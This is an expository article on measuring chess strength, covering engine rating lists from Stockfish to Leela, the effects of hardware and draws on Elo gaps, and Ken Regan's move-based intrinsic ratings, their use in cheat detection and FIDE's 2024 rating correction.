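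An engine that is 2 Elo points stronger than its previous version should score 50.29% against it. If half the games are draws, a match of fixed length needs about 58,000 games to distinguish that score from 50%. No programmer could play that many games at home for every idea. Fishtest runs the games on volunteers' computers. Stockfish gained 120 points in its first twelve months of using Fishtest, and by November 2026 the volunteers' computers had played more than 10.3 billion games. In 2019 one contributor connected a whole data centre, and the Stockfish 11 release note gives a peak of 25,600 games a minute.

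DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a different approach with AlphaZero in December 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules and an untrained neural network. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. AlphaZero then played games against itself, choosing moves with a search that used these estimates. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network was used to play the next games, and this cycle repeated for nine hours.

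AlphaZero then won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64% and a lead of 100 Elo points. In another 1,200 games, starting from twelve popular openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of 78 points. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 and lost 6, a lead of 52 points. All three results show that AlphaZero was stronger when it ran on Google's specialised processors, but the size of its lead varied from 52 to 100 points. The Stockfish team later rated version 11 about 150 points above version 8. That gain was measured against other opponents, so it doesn't show that Stockfish 11 was 50 points stronger than the AlphaZero of 2017.

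Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, applied AlphaZero's method, with volunteers' computers generating the training games. Its large network needs a graphics card to run fast enough. Stockfish uses NNUE, a type of small network borrowed from programmers of shogi (Japanese chess), which doesn't need one. The network's inputs describe where the pieces stand. A move changes only a few inputs, so the engine updates the first stage of the calculation instead of redoing it, and an ordinary processor can evaluate millions of positions a second.

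Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE in September 2020 and was an estimated 130 Elo points stronger than version 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). The developers removed the last of the handwritten scoring rules in 2023. They trained the networks for version 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

### Hardware on the scale

Gains in SSDF's ratings reflect both better programs and faster computers, and the two effects are hardest to separate in 2008. The top rating rose 336 points in a little over two years, from 2902 in June 2006 (Rybka 1.2 on a 1.2 GHz processor) to 3238 in September 2008 (Deep Rybka 3 on four 2.4 GHz cores).

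Four cores at twice the clock speed give eight times as many processor cycles, or three doublings. At SSDF's old figure of 70 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 210 points and software for the other 126. The old figure may be too high for stronger engines, though. Five engines in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) have ratings on both that four-core machine and its successor, which has eight cores at 3.6 GHz. They gained between 28 and 79 points, 54 on average, from three times as many cycles. This is only 34 points per doubling, and the rate would be lower still if it counted the extra work a newer core does in each cycle. At 34 points per doubling, hardware would explain about 100 of the 336 points in 2008. Each 2023 rating has a margin of error of at least 29 points either way, so any split between these two is plausible.

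CCRL largely avoids the problem by giving faster computers less time. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, says that its testers adjust thinking time to match a 3.5 GHz Intel processor, using the speed of Stockfish 10 to compare computers. This works for engines that run on ordinary processors, but it doesn't determine which graphics card Leela should have.

Testers have to choose which hardware to run Leela and Stockfish on, and their choice affects the gap between the two ratings. SSDF ran Leela on an RTX 3060 Ti card and rated it 4 points ahead of Stockfish 16. CCRL's blitz list has the same version of Leela, with another network and an older RTX 2080 card, 89 points behind Stockfish 17.1. Ed Schröder, the programmer of Rebel, reported in *AI Rating List* (2025) that a newer version of Leela beat Stockfish 17.1 by 520 wins to 354 with 2,126 draws, a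 lead of 19 points. Matching the two engines' hardware by price or electricity use instead would change the gap again.

### Thinking time, draws and openings

Measured progress depends on the test, even for one engine family on one processor. Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish versions separately at three speeds, using BayesElo and the same set of openings for all three.

| Time per player | Stockfish 10 (2018) | Stockfish 18 (2026) | Total gain | Gain from version 11 to 12 |
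|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, plus 0.08 a move | 3129 | 3553 | 424 | 168 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 a move | 3322 | 3627 | 305 | 105 |
| 144 seconds, plus 1.12 a move | 3393 | 3665 | 272 | 90 |

Even the slowest of these games are blitz by human standards. At SSDF's speed of 40 moves in two hours, Stockfish 16 was only 80 points above Stockfish 10, plus or minus about 55. On the index, they are between 228 and 386 points apart.

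Draws explain much of this. Suppose that the weaker engine can always draw a share d of the games. Even if the stronger one wins all the others, it scores 1 - d/2, and the gap can't exceed

400 × log10((1 - d/2) / (d/2))

For d = 0.5 the limit is 191 points, and for d = 0.9 it is 35. With more time both engines make fewer mistakes, so d rises and the limit falls. Figures that Carl collected around 2015 in *CCRL draw percentage?* show top engines drawing 48% to 60% of their games. In May 2026 the first ten engines on CCRL's blitz list drew between 75% and 90%. If Stockfish can already draw 90% of its games from such openings against any opponent, a perfect player could finish only 35 Elo points ahead of it in a match.

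The Elo formula has no such limit, so its predictions go wrong when the rating gap is wide. Peter Berger, who sometimes plays new versions of Stockfish and Leela against the old engine Crafty, wrote in the thread with De Billoëz that Crafty always gets at least one draw in about ten slow games. CCRL's blitz ratings put Crafty 819 points below Stockfish 17.1, and for that gap the formula gives about a 16% chance of at least one draw in ten games.

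In the same thread, Kominek described a more striking failure, from an experiment on New Year's Day 2023. The experiment limited versions of Stockfish to a fixed number of positions per move and doubled that number at each step. Up to 262,144 positions, all versions played each other. Above that, each version played only weaker and stronger settings of itself. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11, which have no NNUE, climbed past 4000 with no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. Yet Kominek was sure that version 15.1 would crush version 10 at the top setting.

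The older versions kept beating weaker copies of themselves, and every win added points. The newer ones could always hold a draw from some of the starting positions, so extra thinking brought fewer wins. The ratings were calculated correctly but were several hundred points out because no games linked the upper parts of the curves, and the usual margins of error don't include this kind of error. Kominek advises playing many games between versions. The warning also applies to long chains of opponents, like the one between SSDF's machines of the 1980s and today's engines.

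Testers can reduce the number of draws by choosing the openings. Kominek compared ten leading engines with twelve others that were about 160 points weaker. The games began from 324 starting positions, with kings and rooks on their normal squares and the other pieces shuffled. The gap between the two groups ranged from 84 to 245 points, depending on the starting position. Chess's normal starting position produced the third-smallest gap.

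Pohl's openings give White an advantage of around 1.2 pawns, and each pair of engines plays every opening twice, changing sides. In the 120,000 games of Pohl's *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (2026), White won 49.7%, Black won 0.8%, and the rest were draws. The list therefore tests whether an engine can win with White and avoid losing with Black. Pohl also scores the two games as a unit, so that 1.5–0.5 counts as a full win. This increases Stockfish 17.1's lead over the last engine on the list, Stormphrax, from 187 points to 451, using the same games. The margins of error grow by less than half, so the method makes it easier to tell which engine is stronger, but the 451 points no longer predict the score of individual games.

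### Latest standings

SSDF's list of 31 December 2023 may have been its last, since Kominek called the list defunct in January 2026. It ranks Leela first at 3586, with an error margin of +30/-28, and Stockfish 16 second at 3582, +50/-48. Their match ended 20–20. Leela had lost 24 points since the previous list as it played more games. An earlier version of Leela had entered in first place at 3591, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), and had since slipped to 3569. New leaders tend to fall back because an engine that tops a crowded list after a few hundred games has usually had some luck.

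For standard chess, CCRL's blitz list of 16 May 2026 gives each player two minutes plus one second a move.

| Rank | Engine | Rating | Margin | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | ±10 | 74.8% |
| 2 | Torch v4 | 3785 | ±14 | 79.5% |
| 3 | Obsidian 16.0 | 3778 | ±13 | 80.2% |
| 4 | PlentyChess 6.0.2 | 3775 | ±13 | 82.0% |
| 5–6 | Berserk 20250606 | 3766 | ±14 | 83.7% |
| 5–6 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 3766 | ±13 | 89.9% |
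| 32–33 | Leela 0.29.0 | 3703 | ±11 | 80.2% |

CCRL puts the probability that Stockfish is really stronger than Torch at 83%. Reckless shares fifth place although it ran on one processor core and the engines above it ran on eight. In November 2026, Stockfish was rated about 3650 in CCRL's slower games, at 40 moves in 15 minutes. CCRL keeps a separate rating pool for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces at the start. Reckless led that list in September with a rating of 4101.

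Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026. Its release note gives a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. In Pohl's games at 30 minutes plus five seconds a move, the gain was 30 points, from 3875 to 3905, with error margins of 8 and 3 points. A development version from late October reached 3914, but 3,000 games were too few to show whether it was stronger than version 19.

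## Ken Regan's ratings from the moves themselves, 2011–2026

Ken Regan's method can put engines and people on one scale even if they have never played each other. A strong engine scores every legal move in each position a player faced, and the player's rating depends on how often and by how much the chosen moves fell short of the best. Rating moves rather than results also gives a bigger sample. A professional may play only 50 serious games in a year, but Regan counted about 30 important decisions in each, or 1,500 in all (*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, 2012).

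Regan, who is also an International Master, came to the subject through an accusation of cheating. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager accused Topalov's opponent, Kramnik, of using the engine Fritz 9. Regan (2026) recalls in *Chess Research and Public Interests* that he tried to reproduce the accusation and concluded that the more a move's value exceeds that of the alternatives, the more likely a strong player is to find it. Agreeing with an engine on an obvious recapture is therefore not evidence of cheating.

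### From engine scores to move probabilities

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) turned this principle into a model. It used the engine Rybka 3, which led CCRL's list from 2007 to 2010. Rybka searched each position to a reported depth of 13 half-moves and scored up to 50 moves, dropping any that were more than four pawns worse than the best. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko had rated the world champions in a similar way in 2006, but they scored only the move played and the engine's top-ranked move. Scoring the other moves as well shows how hard the choice was. If five moves are equally good, we would expect a player to choose each about 20% of the time, and it is no mistake to choose one that the engine didn't rank first.

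The next step shrinks errors in lopsided positions. In tournament games, Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, found that players who were about half a pawn ahead made errors almost twice as large as players in level positions. Masters surely don't play half as well with a small advantage. More likely, people judge a difference in value relative to how far ahead or behind they are. If the best move has value v_0 and another has value v_i, both in pawns, the model's scaled error δ_i is the integral of 1/(1 + |z|) from v_i to v_0. When both values are positive, this is

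δ_i = ln(1 + v_0) - ln(1 + v_i)

Dropping from 0.2 pawns ahead to level counts as an error of 0.18. Dropping from 1 pawn ahead to 0.8 counts as only 0.11.

Two parameters describe the player. Sensitivity, s, measures how well the player tells slightly inferior moves from the best one, and a smaller s means a stronger player. Consistency, c, measures how reliably the player avoids bad moves, and a larger c is better. If p_0 is the probability of the best move, the probability of move i is

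p_i = p_0^a, where a = exp((δ_i/s)^c)

Two of Regan's later papers have a minus sign inside the exponential, which would make bad moves more likely than good ones. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p_0. Suppose a position has three moves with scaled errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the exponents are 1, e and e², or 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The three probabilities add up to 1 when p_0 is about 0.65.

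| Scaled error | s = 0.1, c = 0.5 | s = 0.05, c = 0.5 | s = 0.1, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 27% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Halving s makes both errors rarer. Raising c hardly affects the small error but cuts the large one by more than half.

The model treats each move as an independent decision, although players often choose moves as part of a plan. The only chess information it uses is the engine's scores and the move played.

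### Fitting the model to rated players

Regan and Haworth fitted s and c separately at each rating level. They used tournament games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009 in which both players were within about 10 points of a round number such as 2400. They left out the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Each group still had at least 5,000 positions, and the largest had just over 25,000. Rybka needed six to eight hours of processor time for each of more than 6,000 games.

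| FIDE rating, 2006–2009 | s | c | Agreement with Rybka's first choice | Average scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The relationship was smooth from 2700 down to about 2000. Below that it was uneven, and the 1900 group looked slightly worse than the 1800 group.

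Kaufman, who helped design Rybka, thought that it would play at about 2750 at depth 14, and from this Regan and Haworth estimated its rating at depth 13 as 2650 to 2700. The best players in their data were just as strong, so Rybka could misjudge their moves. An engine can still rank players who are better than itself if its mistakes add about the same error to everyone's total. But this argument gives little support for the distances between the ratings, only for their order.

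### Intrinsic performance ratings

A player in sharp games makes more errors than an equally strong player in quiet ones, so a raw average error would be unfair. Regan gets around this by predicting how each player would do on the same positions. To calculate an intrinsic performance rating (IPR), he

1. finds the s and c that best fit the player's moves;
2. uses them to predict the player's average scaled error, AE, on a fixed set of positions from the world championships of 2005–2007;
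3. converts that error to the Elo scale with IPR = 3571 - 15413 × AE.

The last formula is a straight line fitted to the groups rated 2200 to 2700 in 2006–2009. Their predicted errors ran from 0.0883 to 0.0572, which the formula converts to ratings of 2210 and 2689. Every IPR is therefore calibrated to human FIDE ratings from those four years, including the IPRs of engines and of players who died before Elo ratings existed.

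The probabilities also give a standard deviation for the error, and therefore an error margin for the IPR. Early tests suggested that these margins were too narrow, partly because decisions are not independent, so Regan multiplies them by 1.4. The table gives the wider intervals from 2012, along with the figures Regan and Biswas published a year later in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*.

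| Player and match | FIDE rating | IPR (2012) | 95% interval | Moves | IPR (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphy v Anderssen, 1858 | none | 2124 | 1698–2550 | 315 | not given |
| Capablanca v Alekhine, 1927 | none | 2730 | 2585–2876 | 1,034 | not given |
| Fischer v Spassky, 1972 | 2785 | 2650 | 2434–2867 | 680 | 2751 |
| Kasparov v Karpov, 1984–85 | 2715 | 2859 | 2750–2969 | 1,227 | 2823 |
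| Kasparov v Kramnik, 2000 | 2849 | 2851 | 2648–3055 | 435 | 2786 |
| Anand v Topalov, 2010 | 2787 | 2737 | 2506–2969 | 491 | 2766 |
| Both players, all title matches 1972–2010 | 2734 | 2735 | 2703–2767 | 20,934 | 2728 (to 2012) |

The last row is the best evidence for the method. The model was trained on tournament games, mostly between weaker players, yet its estimate for world championship matches was within one point of the players' average rating.

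IPRs for single matches are much less certain. Between 2012 and 2013 Regan changed how the method handled repeated positions, and the conversion became 3475 - 13896 × AE. For the same games, Fischer's 1972 IPR rose by 101 points and Anand's IPR for his 2008 match rose by 144. Regan also compared IPRs with performance ratings for 31 leading players, including himself, at the 2011 Canadian Open. Seven of the performance ratings fell outside even the wider IPR intervals, when only one or two should have. Part of the mismatch comes from the imprecision of the performance ratings, but Regan conceded that the mismatch may limit how well an IPR can predict a performance rating.

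### Did human ratings inflate?

In the 1970s only Fischer and Karpov had ratings above 2700, and by 2011 there were 45 such players. Many people concluded that ratings had inflated, with 150 points a common figure. If so, a 2600-rated player of the 1970s should have played better moves than a 2600-rated player of 2006–2009. The compendium gives these IPRs, each with a margin of 42 to 58 points:

| FIDE rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
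|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |

Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been "little or no" inflation. Averaged over the four levels, the older players were 11 points better, give or take about 35, which rules out inflation of 150 points. The evidence is weaker near the top. At 2500 and 2600 the older players were about 40 points better on average, give or take about 50, and there were too few games for a 2700 group from the 1970s. Modest inflation among grandmasters is therefore possible.

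Regan and colleagues also considered the objection that Karpov would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases. They answered that a rating should reflect the moves played, wherever the player learned them. By that definition, most of the 45 players deserved their ratings.

### Deep Blue on the same scale

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan used the 2011 model to rate both sides in major computer events from 1978 to 2015. The error margins are two standard deviations.

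| Year | Program and event | Score | Program's IPR | Opponents' IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 v David Levy | 1.5/6 | 2120 ± 490 | 2280 ± 415 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, Long Beach | 5.5/7 | 2780 ± 230 | 2400 ± 265 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue v Kasparov | 2/6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue v Kasparov | 3.5/6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | 4/8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
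| 2005 | Hydra v Adams | 5.5/6 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | 4/6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz, Buenos Aires | 9.5/10 | 2905 ± 165 | 2250 ± 265 |
| 2015 | Jonny, World Computer Championship | 7/8 | 2970 ± 110 | 3035 ± 50 (next four programs) |

Deep Blue's IPR of 2850 is almost the same as the 2853 implied by its match score, but this is a coincidence. The 2853 was calculated from Kasparov's official rating, which was 210 points higher than his IPR. Using moves instead of game results did not make the estimate much more precise, because only 205 of Deep Blue's moves qualified. The interval is 2660 to 3040 from the moves and 2655 to 3105 from the six results.

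The IPRs put Deep Blue 265 points ahead of Kasparov in 1997, with a margin of error of about 320 points. This contradicts Kramnik and others who thought that Kasparov had played the better chess. The IPRs also put Deep Blue 305 points ahead in 1996, when it lost the match 4–2.

In all six matches on Regan's list between an engine and Kasparov or Kramnik from 1996 to 2006, the engine scored less than the IPRs predicted. These are the five matches above, except Hydra's against Adams, plus two that Kasparov drew in 2003. Based on the IPRs, the Elo formula predicts about 28 points out of 36 for the engines, but they scored 18.5. The average IPR gap was 244 points, give or take 130, while the results correspond to a gap of only 10.

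One likely reason is that engines tend to rate each other's moves highly. Regan warned that the IPR "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3". Kasparov's slow, unfamiliar style against computers may have had the same effect, if it lowered his accuracy by Rybka's evaluations but gave Deep Blue positions it handled badly. The IPR counts a player's own errors and gives no direct credit for setting the opponent difficult problems. Under either explanation, an IPR gap between an engine and a person overstates the difference in their results.

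The same argument came up in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, a forum discussion among Leto, mar, rbarreira and others about an amateur's ratings of the Deep Blue games. JBNielsen's analysis put Deep Blue about 50 points ahead of Kasparov in 1996 and 200 ahead in 1997. Lyudmil Tsvetkov objected that Rybka understood another engine's tactical moves better than a grandmaster's positional ones. Nielsen replied that modern engines find the correct evaluation whoever made the move, and that a tennis player can win a match while winning fewer games than the loser. The tennis comparison could explain one match, but not why all six differ in the same direction.

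### The top of the scale and perfect play

Regan's table shows clear progress from 1978 to 2005 and none afterwards. Hydra's IPR of 3160 in 2005 is higher than that of the world computer champion ten years later, although engines had improved enormously in between. Regan noted that his measurements probably lose resolution before they reach 3100. For IPRs above 2900, he relied on a published defence of Crafty, the weaker engine that Guid and Bratko had used. But Regan and Biswas had pointed out that Guid and Bratko justified only the order in which they ranked players, not distances on the Elo scale.

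Newer engines have not raised the limit much. In course notes from early 2025 (University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Week 2+*), Regan estimated that Stockfish 16 gives good resolution up to a rating of about 3100 when it searches at least 20 half-moves deep and examines at least five million positions. The method can therefore show that engines passed the best human players, but it can't measure how far ahead they are now.

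The same difficulty affects Regan's estimate for perfect play. A player who makes no errors has an AE of zero, which gives a rating of 3571 in the 2012 formula and 3475 in the 2013 formula. Regan put perfect play below 3600, then below 3500. He supported this by arguing that draws limit the gap between two players' ratings. If a 2800-rated player could draw one game in 50 against a perfect opponent, the opponent's rating would be at most 3598. If Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872, could draw one in 25, it would be at most 3548.

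These are upper limits based on guessed drawing rates, and both are consistent with 3475 but give little reason to prefer it. The formulas are even weaker evidence, because they extend a line fitted between 2200 and 2700 by nearly 900 points, and "no errors" means only that Rybka at depth 13 found none. This test would rate Rybka's own choices at 3571, although its designers' estimates put its playing strength at that depth below 2750. A perfect player would sometimes disagree with Rybka, and the test would lower the player's rating for those correct moves.

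Stockfish's 3792 on CCRL's blitz list is already above both of Regan's figures, but that list has a different anchor.

### Cheating tests and the bend near 2000

FIDE uses Regan's model to look for cheating. The model uses a player's rating to predict how many times the player will choose the engine's top move, and compares this with the actual number. The difference, divided by its standard deviation, is a z-score, and *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) puts the usual threshold for suspicion at around 4. If the model gives a player a 55% chance of matching the engine in each of 200 positions, it expects 110 matches with a standard deviation of about 7, so 138 matches would reach the threshold.

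*Chess Signatures of Play* also criticises the method for summing over positions, because the total doesn't show which ones the player got right. The same applies to an IPR, so two players can have equal IPRs even if one finds the hard moves and slips on easy ones while the other does the reverse. Regan has meanwhile added a third parameter, h, according to the 2025 University at Buffalo talk *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*. Other researchers are combining the two kinds of rating. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes an Elo system in which the quality of the moves affects how ratings change after a game.

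As more games by weaker players became available, Regan found a problem in the human ratings. He counted how often players chose one of Stockfish 16's top three moves without losing more than half a pawn. For games from 2010 to 2019, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3* shows this measure rising with FIDE rating along two straight lines that meet near 2000. Below that point, a 100-point rating gap corresponded to a smaller difference in play than above it.

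Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, had found the same thing from game results. Over five years of games, players with a 200-point advantage scored 68% instead of the expected 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against players near 1400, instead of the expected 8%. Between 1000 and 2000, the real rating gaps were only about 60% as large as the published ones. Sonas blamed the formula for first ratings, which rated many newcomers too low and so took points from everyone else.

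On 1 March 2024, FIDE adopted his remedy and raised every rating between 1000 and 2000:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 - old rating)

A player at 1000 moved up to 1400 and one at 1500 to 1700, while ratings above 2000 stayed the same.

In an interview with Krunic (2024), *Will it become fair enough?*, Regan called his bend an "independent confirmation" of Sonas's proposal. It is independent in that it uses moves instead of results, but not all of his measures agreed. The adjustment worsened the straight-line fit for average scaled error, reducing the share of variation explained from 98.6% to 95.8%. The Elo formula doesn't require either measure to follow a straight line. Sonas's scores are better evidence because they test the formula's predictions.

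Sonas and Regan also agree that top ratings have recently been drifting down. Sonas counted between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or more every January from 2010 and thought that the influx of young players should have produced many more. Regan and colleagues had expected the number to level off at about 22,250 without any fault in the ratings, so the count alone doesn't prove that ratings are drifting down. Regan told Krunic that the pandemic had worsened the drift by freezing the ratings of fast-improving children, and guessed that elite players had lost 25 to 50 points, which is close to the normal uncertainty in a rating.

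By January 2025 both agreement with Stockfish and average scaled error followed straight lines, and Regan called the correction "in good order". His one remaining doubt was about FIDE's new minimum rating of 1400, because some players were making larger errors than that rating implies. He suggested letting ratings fall to 1200 or lower.
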